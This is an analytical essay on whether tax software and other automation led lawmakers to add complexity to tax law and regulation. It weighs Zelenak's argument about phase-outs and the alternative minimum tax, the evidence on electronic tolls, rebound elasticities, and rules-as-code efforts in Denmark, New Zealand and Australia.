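For businesses, the official numbers are an even weaker guide to what automation has achieved. Brady reports that one form, the 1099-B, accounts for 2.18 billion of the 6.93 billion hours, more than all individual returns combined. Brokers use it to report their customers' sales of shares and other assets. The IRS expects 4.36 billion of these forms, so its estimate works out to half an hour each. That must be too high, because brokers' computers generate the forms in bulk. By contrast, Brady's figure of $157.1 billion for out-of-pocket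 costs is too low, because the IRS has not yet estimated the expense of many forms.

### How cheaper rules can lead to more rules

If software halves the cost of complying with a rule, the total cost of compliance falls by half only if the number of rules stays the same. In *Should We Blame TurboTax for Tax Code Complexity?*, Marron wrote that people with tax software "will accept greater complexity" and called such reactions "practically a law of nature." The size of the reaction matters more than its existence, though, and economists describe that size with an elasticity. Here the elasticity measures how strongly the number of rules responds when the cost of complying with each one changes:

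new number of rules = old number of rules × (old cost per rule ÷ new cost per rule)^elasticity

Suppose the businesses in a small country face 1,000 rules, and each rule takes a business one hour a year to follow. Software then cuts the time to half an hour per rule.

| Elasticity | Number of rules | Hours per business | Possible pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 million |
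| 0.5 | 1,414 | 707 | 1 million |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 million |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 1,414 | 4 million |

Businesses spend less time on compliance than the original 1,000 hours if the elasticity is below 1, and more if it is above 1. Economists call the second outcome backfire or the Jevons paradox.

If lawmakers add any rules when compliance gets easier, people have more to understand. At an elasticity of 0.5, each business saves 293 hours a year and has little reason to complain. But anyone trying to understand the whole rulebook must read 414 more rules, and twice as many pairs of rules could conflict. Most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to check which ones aren't. A falling compliance burden can therefore hide a growing oversight problem, because businesses notice the hours they spend complying but not the reading they skip.

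Nobody has measured this elasticity for law. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang 2026), an essay in the New York University Law Review's online edition, summarizes the evidence from other fields. A 2016 review of energy efficiency found that households and firms typically use up 20 to 40 percent of the expected saving by consuming more, and that price effects in oil markets add another 20 to 30 percent. A 2007 British report concluded that full backfire may be rare. Roads are a more extreme case, since a study of US cities found that traffic on urban interstates grew almost one for one with their capacity.

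If rules followed the pattern of household energy use, the invented example would lose 20 to 40 percent of its expected saving and end up with 1,200 to 1,400 rules. If they followed the pattern of urban interstates, the number would be much higher. But in both cases, as with Marron's fuel-efficient cars, the people who save also decide how much to consume, so neither comparison helps much in estimating the likely number of rules.

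The rebound also depends on how much of the work of obeying a rule is paperwork. If a rule takes a factory ten hours a year, nine spent maintaining a filter and one spent documenting the maintenance, software that halves the documentation reduces the total by only 5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of such rules would grow from 1,000 to 1,026. Any rebound should therefore be strongest for tax forms, reports and disclosures, where most of the work is figuring out what to do and proving that it was done.

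### Would new regulation replace the lost work?

Chang argues that AI will increase the total amount of legal work, partly because of regulation. Compliance costs have acted as an "implicit brake" on new rules because policymakers had to weigh their goals against the burden of achieving them. If AI makes compliance cheap, the brake weakens and new regulations may multiply. People would have to interpret each one, design a compliance program, monitor the results, respond to enforcement and litigate disputes, which could recreate the work that AI had displaced.

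Chang also describes groups that would keep the process going. Firms that have paid for compliance systems come to prefer stability to reform. Agencies hire staff to run complex programs and then resist simplification that would reduce their authority. Legislators respond to new problems by adding requirements on top of old ones.

The argument holds only if compliance burdens limited how many rules officials made before software eased those burdens. Chang cites research on how officials weigh paperwork against other goals, such as keeping ineligible people out of a benefit program. The research shows that officials consider burdens when they design a policy, but not that burdens lead them to make fewer rules.

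The road toll study that Gleckman cited, Finkelstein's *E-ZTAX*, offers more direct evidence about how officials behave. Finkelstein found that under electronic collection, tolls rose and toll setting became less sensitive to the electoral calendar, as one would expect if officials had worried that voters would notice an increase. But officials have less reason to add an intricate rule merely because nobody would notice, since it may not bring in money as a higher toll does.

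Even if AI reduced the cost of every task equally, new regulation could replace all the lost compliance work only if the elasticity were at least 1. The energy evidence in Chang's essay suggests that a partial rebound is more common. Chang says only that the mechanism "may" operate, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Legal work could also grow without new rules. Chang notes that low-income Americans get inadequate or no help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. If AI let legal aid offices represent more tenants, lawyers would be busier under the same housing law. A rise in legal employment would therefore be poor evidence that regulation had rebounded.

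Chang's main historical parallel is air pollution. As pollution-control equipment improved and became cheaper, regulators set stricter standards and covered more pollutants. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act ran to 328 pages and were far more complex than the original 1970 statute. Chang writes that this happened "despite, or because of," better technology, and the parallel depends on which explanation is right. Strict standards can themselves push firms to develop cheaper equipment. The 1990 amendments also added programs for acid rain and toxic air pollutants, which would have required many pages whatever the equipment cost. Cheaper equipment also lowers the cost of cleaning the air itself, while compliance software does not.

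Firms' preference for stability only partly supports the argument. A company that has spent millions on a compliance system may oppose repealing the rules the system was built for, but it may also oppose new rules that would force it to rebuild the system. Its investment is therefore a better explanation for why old rules survive than for why new ones are added.

Another of Chang's examples is closer to a rebound in the length of texts. Law offices adopted word processors in the 1970s and 1980s, and their documents became longer, though here too the people who saved the effort decided how much to write. Federal appeals courts had set a fifty-page limit on briefs when most lawyers used typewriters. By 1998 the rules committee considered that limit "virtually meaningless," because computers let lawyers fit so much more on a page. The courts responded by limiting the number of words. Congress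 could adopt a similar limit for its statutes, but no higher authority will impose one.

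## Whether tax software made tax law more complex

According to Zelenak, a law professor at Duke, there was once an unwritten limit on how complex Congress could make tax calculations, because ordinary households had to be able to work out their tax with a pencil. If Congress had demanded pages of arithmetic from millions of people, those who prepared their own returns would have complained loudly, and those who paid a preparer would have objected to the higher fee. Even the preparation firms might have protested if they couldn't find enough staff able to do the sums. Software removed this limit, he argues, and Congress then imposed more computational complexity on more people than ever before.

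His claim covers only the arithmetic, and he accepts that software helps modestly with record-keeping and data entry. He combines two of the argument's premises, that the burden of calculating by hand restrained Congress and that Congress added complexity once that burden was gone. His evidence comes from the alternative minimum tax and phase-outs.

### How the two provisions work

Congress created a minimum tax in 1969, aimed at rich people who used so many tax breaks that they owed little or nothing. It took roughly its present form in 1978. After working out the ordinary tax, a taxpayer adds back deductions the minimum tax doesn't allow, subtracts an exemption and applies separate rates to see whether the resulting tax is higher.

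By the 2000s the tax had drifted from its original target. Zelenak reports that in 2006 state and local tax deductions made up 71 percent of the value of the tax breaks it took back, and personal exemptions, the allowances for the taxpayer and family members, another 19 percent. In 2007 the tax applied to 47 percent of taxpayers with incomes between $200,000 and $500,000, but only 37 percent of those with more than $1 million.

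A phase-out gradually shrinks a tax benefit as income rises. For example, when Congress introduced the earned income tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975, a worker who earned $4,000 could get a credit of $400. Each dollar above $4,000 reduced the credit by ten cents, so it ran out at $8,000.

Phase-outs also change how much of any extra pay people keep. Zelenak imagines a couple who know their marginal tax rate, the rate on their next dollar of income, is 25 percent. They expect an extra $1,000 of pay to leave them $750. But their income is in the range where the child tax credit shrinks, so the extra pay costs them $50 of credit as well as $250 of tax. They keep $700, so their true marginal rate is 30 percent.

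One phase-out takes a few lines of arithmetic, but several can apply to the same household. In 2009 a married couple with one child gradually lost the child credit as their income rose from $110,000 to about $129,000, and the deduction for student loan interest as it rose from $120,000 to $150,000. At $125,000, an extra dollar could reduce both. A couple working by hand would need a separate worksheet for each benefit and would have to combine the results to find their marginal rate.

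### The growth of software and of complex provisions

Zelenak bases his case mainly on two upward trends over the same period. The table shows his figures, with blank cells for years where he gives none.

| Tax year | Returns prepared on a computer | People who owed the minimum tax | Returns that phase-outs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | none | 20,000 | |
| 1987 | 13% | | |
| 1997 | 67% | | |
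| 2001 | 80% | 1.3 million | |
| 2004 | | | over 60 million |
| 2005 | | 4.0 million | |
| 2006 | 89% | 4.0 million | over 70 million |

The phase-out counts come from the National Taxpayer Advocate, an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests. Phase-outs affected about half of the 138.4 million individual returns that Americans filed for 2006. The true number may be higher, because the count may leave out people who lost a benefit entirely because their incomes were too high.

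The Taxpayer Relief Act of 1997 created the child tax credit, two education credits, a deduction for student loan interest and two kinds of savings account, each with its own phase-out. Computers prepared two-thirds of returns by then, and Zelenak thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence. He also argues that when Congress let the minimum tax spread after 2001, lawmakers had little reason to fear complaints about the arithmetic because computers already prepared four out of five returns.

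He also says that it would probably be impossible to prove a direct causal link. One difficulty is that only 2001 and 2006 have figures for both software and the minimum tax. Between those years, the share of computer-prepared returns rose by just nine percentage points, while the number of people who owed the tax tripled. The biggest rise in software use had come a decade earlier. A defender could plausibly reply that Congress had to wait until nearly everyone had software, since even a minority still doing their returns by hand could complain loudly. But that makes the theory harder to test, because it would fit a delay of almost any length.

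Causation could also have run the other way, with complicated law leading people to use software. But Zelenak attributes much of the growth in software use between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s to H&R Block, a large tax preparer, switching its offices from pencils to software. Complicated law may have been one reason for the switch, but a large office business was likely to computerize in those years anyway. Congress may also have had reasons unrelated to software for making the law more complex.

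### Phase-outs in the pencil era

Congress enacted phase-outs long before anyone had tax software. In 1954 it allowed a deduction of up to $600 for the care of dependents, reduced by a dollar for every dollar of a couple's income above $4,500. The earned income tax credit followed in 1975. In 1983 Congress began to tax Social Security benefits, using what Zelenak calls "a complex formula." The Tax Reform Act of 1986 added a 5 percent tax on a range of higher incomes to take back the benefit of personal exemptions and of the lowest tax bracket. People in that range paid a marginal rate of 33 percent, while people below and above it paid 28 percent. Computers prepared only about one return in eight at the time.

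The timing also fits poorly with the idea that software led to the two phase-outs Zelenak condemns most strongly. In 1990 Congress replaced the 5 percent tax with a limit on itemized deductions and a phase-out of personal exemptions. The exemption shrank by two percentage points for each $2,500 of income over a threshold, a calculation that should have annoyed preparers who worked by hand. Some smaller preparers had already switched to software, and lawmakers may have foreseen that the rest would follow. But H&R Block, the country's largest preparer, was only testing software in a few places that year and did not finish converting its offices until 1993.

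The older phase-outs also reached the most people. In 1998 the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises Congress on tax law, identified 18 phase-outs and estimated how many taxpayers had a different marginal rate because of each of the main ones. The earned income credit's phase-out changed the rates of 11.7 million people, and the Social Security provision changed the rates of 5.0 million. The phase-outs of the new education credits affected only 1.2 million people, and that of the child credit affected 0.6 million. Congress had enlarged both of the older provisions since introducing them, so software may have played some part in their reach.

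After 1997 Congress introduced phase-outs more slowly, although software kept spreading. In 2001 it voted to repeal the two it had enacted in 1990. The repeal began in 2006 and took full effect in 2010, and Congress extended it through 2012, but both phase-outs returned in 2013. Zelenak considers whether a 1998 law requiring official analyses of tax complexity explains the slowdown, but rejects the idea because the law had not held back the minimum tax. If software had removed the barrier to phase-outs, something else must explain why Congress became less willing to add them.

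Data on Form 1040, the main individual tax form, cover a longer period. The figures below come from the National Taxpayers Union (2012), which campaigns for lower taxes.

| Tax year | Lines on Form 1040 | Pages of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 24 | 4 |
| 1955 | 28 | 16 |
| 1965 | 54 | 17 |
| 1975 | 67 | 39 |
| 1985 | 68 | 52 |
| 1995 | 66 | 84 |
| 2005 | 76 | 142 |
| 2011 | 77 | 189 |

The form nearly tripled in length between 1945 and 1975, when everybody filled it in by hand. Over the next 36 years it gained only ten lines, while its instructions kept growing. This gives Zelenak's argument some support, because the instructions contain many of the worksheets that software completes without showing the user. But the instruction booklet's growth shows no clear break when software arrived. It grew by 129 percent between 1965 and 1975, and by 69 percent between 1995 and 2005. The longer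 booklet may also partly reflect the IRS's choice to explain more.

### Which calculations Congress chose to add

Software makes every kind of arithmetic easy, so its spread should have encouraged other tedious calculations as well as phase-outs. For example, Congress uses percentage floors, which let people deduct only the part of an expense that exceeds a share of their income. In 2009, taxpayers could deduct only medical costs above 7.5 percent of income. Congress also uses phase-ins, which increase a benefit as income rises. Both are about as tedious to calculate as phase-outs, but neither multiplied as software spread.

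Zelenak notices this himself and replies that floors and phase-ins serve neither of the two purposes he finds behind Congress's phase-outs. One was to raise taxes on people with high incomes without openly raising their rates, and he puts the two 1990 provisions in this group. The other was to aim a new benefit at people with low or middle incomes while limiting its cost to the budget, as with the child credit and the education credits.

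The reply is reasonable, but it gives software a smaller role. If Congress adds complexity only where it serves another purpose, software at most lets lawmakers do what they already want. Supporting the argument would then require evidence that lawmakers wanted more phase-outs in earlier decades but held back because of the arithmetic. The phase-outs of 1954, 1975, 1983 and 1986 suggest that the arithmetic did not always stop them.

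Congress also did not enact some ideas that software had made practical. In 1999 the Senate passed a bill to let married couples file separately at single people's rates whenever that would save them tax. A couple working by hand would have had to prepare one joint return and two separate ones to compare them. A program can do most of that in moments, although the couple must still decide which spouse claims which items. The bill never became law. Economists have also shown that an ideal income tax might charge a slightly different rate on every dollar. Software could easily calculate such a tax, but Congress has not adopted one.

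Zelenak's clearest example of a tool changing tax rules concerns interest on loans. The IRS used to let taxpayers calculate interest on some loans by the Rule of 78s, a shortcut named for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 12. On a one-year loan, it assigns 12/78 of the interest to the first month, 11/78 to the second and so on. The shortcut is easy but inaccurate. In 1982 Hewlett-Packard began selling a popular handheld financial calculator, and in 1983 the IRS stopped accepting the shortcut for most loans. The ruling did not mention calculators, but Zelenak doubts that the timing was a coincidence. If he is right, officials pay attention to what people can calculate. But the IRS was correcting an error, and it is an agency, not a legislature seeking votes.

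Zelenak answers the rival explanations as a group by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest adequate explanation is usually the best. For example, he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if Congress had decided that fairness required more complicated taxes just as software arrived. But other explanations do not require lawmakers to have changed their minds. Lawmakers have always wanted to offer benefits that cost less than they appear to, and to avoid voting for higher rates. The minimum tax has an even more specific explanation.

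### Why the minimum tax spread

Between 2001 and 2005, the number of people who owed the minimum tax more than tripled, although Congress had barely changed that tax. Suppose a couple owe $46,000 under the ordinary rules and $44,000 under the minimum tax. They pay the larger amount, $46,000, so the minimum tax adds nothing to their bill. Congress then cuts their ordinary tax to $41,000 and leaves the minimum tax as it was. The minimum tax is now the larger amount, so they pay an extra $3,000, for a total of $44,000. The $5,000 tax cut saves them only $2,000, and they now owe the minimum tax.

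This happened to millions of households after the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. Inflation had the same effect. Congress adjusted the ordinary tax for rising prices each year but not the minimum tax's exemption, so the minimum tax gradually reached people whose incomes had only kept up with prices. More people had to use the rules, even though the rules had not become more intricate.

Zelenak, who knows this history, claims that Congress would not have dared to leave the minimum tax out of the tax cuts if millions of voters had needed to fill in the form by hand. He calls this a reasonable surmise and says that nobody can be certain. There is also a simpler motive, which is that reducing the minimum tax as well would have made the tax cuts more expensive in any decade, with or without tax software.

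Congress still showed some restraint. In most years it passed a temporary "patch" that raised the exemption from the alternative minimum tax. Without one, 34.8 million people would have owed the tax in 2010, according to an estimate that Zelenak cites. Lawmakers were evidently unwilling to let that happen, even though most of those people had software. They may have feared complaints about the amount owed, which software does not change, more than complaints about the form.

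The official complexity analyses offer similar evidence. In 1998 Congress told the IRS to report every year on the sources of complexity in tax law, and told the Joint Committee to analyze the complexity of bills that would affect many people. The first IRS report, in 2000, singled out the minimum tax. The following year the Joint Committee warned that the proposed tax cuts would cause the minimum tax to affect an estimated 18 million more returns by 2010. Congress passed the cuts anyway. The IRS never filed a second report, and Zelenak found no sign that anyone in Congress complained. He concludes that lawmakers who no longer face public anger about tax arithmetic will not restrain themselves merely because an official tells them to. But the episode is equally consistent with complexity never having mattered much to them.

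### The tax laws of 2017 and 2025

Seven years after Zelenak's essay, Congress cut back the minimum tax. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 raised the tax's exemption and repealed or reduced some of the largest tax breaks that the minimum tax took back. It also raised the income at which the exemption began to shrink, from $160,900 to $1 million for married couples, according to BloombergQuint's *Trump's Tax Cut Was Very Good to the $200,000-to-$1 Million Set*. The number of minimum tax filings fell from 5 million in 2017 to 244,007 in 2018, and the tax's revenue fell from $36.4 billion to $4 billion.

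The change saved some people time as well as money. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favors simpler taxes, estimated that the change saved $4.6 billion in compliance costs, which suggests that complying with the tax had still been a burden despite software.

So large a cut is hard to reconcile with the idea that complexity only grows once software has spread, though it does not refute Zelenak, who wrote that Congress could still choose restraint. But the cut looks much more like an effort to lower people's taxes than a response to complaints about a form. About four-fifths of the fall in filings came from people with incomes between $200,000 and $1 million, a group that pays a lot of tax and had resented the minimum tax for years. While software was common, Congress let the minimum tax spread when that made other tax cuts cheaper, and shrank it when it wanted to cut taxes further.

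The relief was due to expire after 2025. The Tax Policy Center's *How did the TCJA change the AMT?* (2020) projected that 6.7 million people would owe the minimum tax in 2026 if Congress did nothing. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made the larger exemption permanent, according to an updated note in ThinkAdvisor's *What is the alternative minimum tax (AMT) exemption?* (2024). But from 2026, people above the threshold lose 50 cents of exemption for each extra dollar of income, up from 25 cents, so each extra dollar adds $1.50 to the income subject to the minimum tax. The law also raised the deduction for state and local taxes, which lowers ordinary tax but not the minimum tax, so some households will start to owe the minimum tax, much as others did after 2001. Financial Planning's *5 key questions to calculate the new alternative minimum tax* predicts that more households will owe it,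 though fewer than before the 2017 law.

The 2025 law added far more new phase-outs. Its deductions for tips, overtime pay, older taxpayers and car loan interest all shrink as income rises. Brookings (2026) describes the first three as targeted and temporary. According to a newsletter from the accounting firm Beachlife CPA (2025), the deduction for older taxpayers is $6,000, reduced by 6 percent of income above $75,000, or above $150,000 for a married couple.

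A single retiree with an income of $85,000 is $10,000 over the threshold, so the deduction falls by $600 to $5,400. It reaches zero at an income of $175,000. Between $75,000 and $175,000, each extra $1,000 of income raises taxable income by $1,060. If the retiree is in the 22 percent bracket, the tax on that $1,000 is $233.20 instead of $220.

These deductions look like the kind of law that Zelenak predicted. Congress wanted to favor certain groups and limit the cost, and gave each benefit its own formula. But the retiree's sum takes a minute with a calculator and is no harder than the 1954 formula. The promise to stop taxing tips came from a presidential campaign, and it would have been popular with waiters even without tax software. If software made a difference, it was probably by letting Congress add all four deductions at once to a tax that already had so many.

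### Politics as a source of complexity

Alan Auerbach, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, blames the tax code's complexity on the growing use of the tax system for goals other than raising revenue. Congress now uses tax breaks to encourage people to buy homes, go to college and pay for child care, and to encourage firms to hire workers and buy equipment. Each tax break needs rules about who qualifies. Auerbach told the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that he knew of no major tax law apart from the 1986 act that had simplicity as a stated objective. On this account, the code would have become more complex even without tax software.

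Complexity may also lead to more complexity. People often fail to claim tax breaks that are hard to understand. James Mahon and Eric Zwick studied a provision that lets companies with losses claim refunds of earlier taxes, and found that only 37 percent of eligible companies had claimed. The rest left $170 billion with the government between 1998 and 2011. The school's article suggests that when a tax break has less effect than lawmakers intended, they add more breaks, which makes the code still harder to use. Software should weaken this cycle, since a good program finds breaks that its user has never heard of.

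Tax software should also weaken one motive for making tax breaks obscure. The Stanford economist John Cochrane says that if the government makes a tax advantage obscure enough, only the people who really care about it will claim it, and the government saves the cost of giving it to everyone else. He calls this "price discrimination by needless complexity." Once a program offers the break to everyone who qualifies, obscurity no longer saves money. Lawmakers would then have to limit the cost openly, for example with a phase-out.

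Comparing US states helps separate politics from technology, because states set their own income taxes but their residents can buy similar software. Slemrod (2005), in *The Etiology of Tax Complexity*, measured complexity by the number of lines on each state's tax forms and pages in its instruction booklets. Taxes tended to be more complex in states that paid their legislators more and in states where fewer people voted.

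The voting result is some of the better evidence for the premise that public pressure restrains complexity. If voters punish complicated taxes, legislators have less to fear where fewer people vote. But this is a correlation across fewer than 50 states, and complicated taxes might put people off politics. The pay result points to a cause on the lawmakers' side, since better-paid legislators probably have more time and staff and so can write more detailed law.

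Divided government, in which the president's party does not control both houses of Congress, may also have made tax law more complex. Writers on legislation often repeat a finding that it makes laws 65 percent more complex. That figure comes from Shaffer's *Power in Text* (2020), which used software to analyze 4,296 federal laws enacted between 1993 and 2014. It applies only to prominent laws, defined as those mentioned in a well-known annual review of Congress, which were about 18 percent of the total. The gap for these laws was still over 50 percent after Shaffer controlled for policy area and other factors. Among the other laws, he found no real difference between divided and unified government.

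Shaffer's measure is based on which public bodies each law names and how often they share responsibility for a task. A law that makes the State Department and the Defense Department run an aid fund together scores higher than one that gives the fund to a single department. The measure has little to do with tax arithmetic, so a tax with a hundred phase-outs could score close to zero if the IRS ran it alone. Shaffer's explanation for higher scores is that lawmakers who distrust the president want more bodies to check what the president does. *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law* (Farhang and Yaver, 2016) offers a similar explanation for laws enacted between 1947 and 2008.

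Even so, divided government became common at about the same time as software. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Schneier on Security), Schneier and Sanders count seven divided governments among the 34 Congresses from 1900 to 1970, and 20 among the 28 since then. If divided government affects legal complexity, comparing complexity with software use will therefore pick up some of that effect. The major tax laws do not follow divided government closely, though. Congress passed the phase-outs of 1990 and 1997 under divided government, but one party controlled both Congress and the White House when the tax laws of 2003, 2017 and 2025 passed.

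A much larger study, *Divided We Legislate* (Cowburn, Hurka and colleagues, 2026), used language models to rate the sentences of all 44,346 public laws that Congress enacted from 1873 to 2025. It suggests that Congress generally wrote more precise law when the parties fought more, and that this link has grown stronger in the modern era. Among laws that Congress had to pass, however, conflict went with vaguer provisions. Precise law can be simple or complicated to calculate, so this does not explain the spread of phase-outs. It does show that the way Congress writes law has changed for reasons unrelated to taxpayers' computers.

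### What toll roads show

None of these studies observed lawmakers before and after a technology made their rules easier to obey. Finkelstein's study of electronic tolls comes closest. She collected the toll histories of 123 American roads, bridges and tunnels, which adopted electronic collection at different times between 1987 and 2005 or not at all. This let her compare toll changes at places that had adopted it with toll changes at places that had not. She found no sign that traffic, revenue or tolls had already been changing unusually before adoption.

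Drivers who paid tolls electronically knew much less about the price. In a survey of people who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show, 85 percent of those who paid electronically gave the wrong toll, compared with 31 percent of those who paid cash. Officials set tolls as if they knew this. While drivers paid cash, toll increases were about 75 percent smaller in election years than in other years. That difference disappeared with electronic collection, and the chance of an increase in a given year almost doubled. Once about 60 percent of payments were electronic, tolls were 20 to 40 percent higher than they would otherwise have been.

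The study is good evidence that technology can free officials from a political restraint. But electronic payment saves drivers the trouble of stopping and counting out coins, and it hides the price. The argument about tax software depends on the added convenience, and Finkelstein tested whether this convenience alone could explain the higher tolls.

In 1985 a driver paid 11 times along the length of New Jersey's Garden State Parkway but only twice on the New Jersey Turnpike. Electronic collection therefore saved much more effort on roads like the Parkway. If officials had raised tolls because paying had become less of a nuisance, the increases should have been larger on those roads. She found weak evidence of the opposite. She also looked at 40 bridges and tunnels that had switched from collecting tolls in both directions to collecting them in only one. Drivers then stopped half as often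 but still handed over the money, and she found little sign that tolls rose.

So officials seem to have responded to drivers' ignorance of the price rather than to the effort drivers saved. This weakens the simplest argument about tax software, that Congress adds complexity because filing has become less work. The toll study gives more support to Zelenak's account of phase-outs as disguised tax increases, because a tax program shows the total owed but a user may never notice that a phase-out has raised their marginal rate. Yet the two clearest examples date from 1990, when many preparers still worked by hand, and the provisions may have hidden the increase well enough without software.

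The comparison has other limits. Finkelstein warns that the effect could be the opposite for taxes that take a larger share of people's budgets, such as income tax. Drivers who paid electronically and guessed the toll wrong usually guessed too high, so officials were not exploiting a belief that tolls were low.

Research on withholding has a similar gap. Dušek's *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?* (2006) studied the American states that began withholding income tax from paychecks between the 1940s and the 1970s. Collections immediately rose 24 percent with tax rates unchanged, and the states came to rely more on income tax. But Finkelstein points out that states seem to have adopted withholding when demand for bigger government was already growing. Both studies also measure how much money governments took rather than how complicated the rules became.

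### Data that could settle the question

A direct test would need to measure the arithmetic required to calculate taxes separately from the length of the law. Researchers could invent a fixed set of households, such as a waiter, a retired couple and a family with a child in college, and count the steps needed to calculate each one's tax under the rules of every year since 1950. Because the households would stay the same, changes in jobs or family size could not affect the count. If Zelenak is right, the number of steps should have risen slowly while people calculated their taxes by hand and faster once software had spread.

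That comparison would still be affected by anything else that changed in the same decades. A better one would compare provisions that need a lot of calculation with provisions that need a lot of record-keeping. Under Auerbach's explanation, Congress has reason to add both kinds. Software makes only the calculation much easier, so if software caused the growth, the calculation-heavy provisions should have multiplied faster.

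Researchers could compare states before and after tax software arrived, as Finkelstein did with roads, to see whether legislatures added more phase-outs soon afterward. They would need to know when tax programs began to cover each state's return, how many residents used them each year, and when the legislature added or removed each phase-out. If states where software came late had added phase-outs just as quickly, that would be evidence against Zelenak's explanation. Researchers would also have to account for the complexity that many states take on by copying parts of federal tax law, and for the possibility that software companies started with the states whose returns were hardest.

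Committee records could test the premise that hand calculation restrained lawmakers. If it did, records from before the 1990s should show members or their staff dropping or simplifying bills because taxpayers could not have managed the calculations, and that objection should become rare as software spreads. The staffer's "Turbo Tax" joke that Gleckman remembered fits the late stage of this change, but a few dozen documented cases from both periods would be much stronger evidence.

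## How automation can make rules simpler

Tax software may weaken Congress's reasons to limit complexity because it does taxpayers' work for them. But a government that automates its own work can have more reason to simplify. A ministry that has to turn a statute into a working program discovers every gap in it, and an agency that fills in its citizens' tax returns bears the cost of each complicated provision. Governments have tried both, and they have also used language models to search millions of words of law for rules that nobody needs any more.

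### Turning a benefit rule into a program

Programmers have been translating statutes into code since at least the 1980s. CRA cites Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London, who in 1986 published parts of the British Nationality Act as logical rules that a computer could run. Rules as code is the proposal that governments should themselves publish an official version of a rule as a computer program, ideally written together with the legal text. Companies that make payroll software or benefit calculators would then not each need their own translation.

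Suppose a parliament creates a winter heating grant. A household with a child under five receives $400 if its income is below $30,000, and the grant falls by $1 for every $10 of income above $20,000. The rule is short and seems clear. A programmer might start with this:

```
if child_under_5 and income < 30000:
    grant = 400 - (income - 20000) / 10
else:
    grant = 0
```

The programmer then tests the program with some incomes. A household with $22,000 gets $200, as parliament intended. But a household with $15,000 gets $900, because the program subtracts a negative number, and one with $29,000 gets minus $500, so it would owe money. A clerk would not have made either mistake. The programmer adds instructions to keep the grant between zero and $400.

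The second mistake also points to a flaw in the law. The grant reaches zero at an income of $24,000, so the $30,000 limit has no effect on it. Perhaps the drafters meant the grant to fall by $1 for every $25, which would bring it to zero at $30,000. If another law gives free school meals to every household that qualifies for the heating grant, families with incomes between $24,000 and $30,000 may get the meals by qualifying for a grant of $0.

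The facts the program needs can also be unclear. "Income" could mean income before or after tax, last year or this month. A child may spend half of each week with each parent, or turn five in the middle of the winter. Clerks can settle such cases as they come up, perhaps differently in different offices, but the program needs an answer before it can pay anyone.

For separated parents, the drafters could give the grant to whichever parent already receives child benefit, which requires no new definition and uses data the government already has. Or they could split the grant by the number of nights the child spends at each address, which would add a page to the law and require parents to start recording those nights. Coding the rule forces drafters to choose a definite answer, but the program can handle either one, so the rule gets simpler only if they choose the simpler answer.

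### Digital-ready law in Denmark and New Zealand

Denmark has tried to push its drafters towards that choice. Its political parties agreed in January 2018 that new legislation should be digital-ready, meaning that public authorities can administer it digitally, and ministries have had to assess their bills for this since July of that year. The first of the agreement's seven principles calls for simple and clear rules, and others call for automated case processing and for using the same concepts and data across authorities. In the heating example, these principles favor the solution that relies on child benefit.

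The assessment comes while a ministry can still easily change its bill, which is the best time to catch a clause like the useless $30,000 limit. But a government can still choose a complicated rule, and older statutes stay as they are until somebody amends them. Showing whether Danish law has become simpler would require comparing similar rules from before and after 2018, since the number of bills assessed doesn't measure simplicity.

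In early 2018, a New Zealand team of policy staff, legislative drafters and programmers spent three weeks trying the method on two existing statutes, one on rebates of local property taxes and one on holiday pay. Their *Better Rules* report concluded that it is hard to produce machine-readable rules from laws that weren't written for that purpose, and recommended that the three professions work together from the start. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, took a similar position in *Cracking the Code* (2020). It described "rules as code" as a change in how governments make rules, not just a translation of finished rules into code.

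The holiday pay law shows how software problems can lead to simpler rules. Payroll systems applied the law wrongly for years, and many employers, including public hospitals, had to repay staff. In 2025 the government announced that it would replace the law with a simpler one under which leave builds up with hours worked. The cost to government bodies probably helped bring about that decision.

Many supporters of machine-readable law want something more modest. The newsletter post *Computing can help fix red tape—but it shouldn't write the rules* proposes publishing structured data and machine-readable rules alongside the legal text. CRA would also keep the legal text authoritative, and wants agencies to start with their most important regulations. This approach puts less pressure on drafters, because an agency that codes a law after it has passed has to work around the flaws it finds.

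### Rules that need judgment

One objection to rules as code is that it favors rigid rules over judgment. For example, a law could offer help to families "in need" and let caseworkers decide who qualifies, but programmers would much prefer an income limit. CRA accepts that executable rules suit precise, measurable requirements, such as checking a payment against a sanctions list, and are less suitable where officials have to interpret the law or use discretion.

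Replacing judgment with a number can make a rule simpler but less fair. If the heating grant depends on last year's income, a parent who lost a well-paid job in January gets nothing. Parliament may then add an exception for people who have lost their jobs, another for people who have separated, and a definition of each. Automation can thus turn a vague two-word rule into several pages of precise ones. Governments can avoid this by coding the ordinary cases and letting an official decide the unusual ones, but they must then keep paying caseworkers.

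### Australia's abandoned benefit calculator

Australia automated its welfare payments decades ago without simplifying the law first. Services Australia, the agency that pays pensions and benefits, later hired the technology company Infosys to replace the part of its 1980s computer system that calculates how much each person should get. The government abandoned the replacement, called the Entitlement Calculation Engine, in 2023 after spending about A$191 million.

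Complex law was probably part of the problem. An Australian benefit can depend on a person's income, assets, rent, age and partner, all of which may change during the year, and a new system has to handle every combination correctly. But the old system was already applying the same law to millions of people, so the law was not too complex for a computer. Reproducing decades of rules in new software is harder than running the existing system, and large government computer projects also fail because of poor management or unsuitable technology. Simpler law would have made the project smaller, but it could still have failed.

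The government dropped the calculator and kept the benefit rules. Simplifying them would have meant cutting some people's payments or spending more on others. Having to write a rule as code is most likely to simplify it when the rule is new, the drafters and programmers work together, and nobody yet depends on the details.

### When the government fills in the return

In much of Europe, the tax agency sends people a return already filled in with information from employers and banks. The taxpayer checks it, corrects any mistakes and accepts it. This gives the agency its own reasons to want simple rules. If parliament creates a deduction for something that no employer or bank reports, such as a hairdresser's mileage, the agency cannot fill in that line and has to handle taxpayers' corrections. Its officials can object while parliament is considering the bill, when few taxpayers are paying attention.

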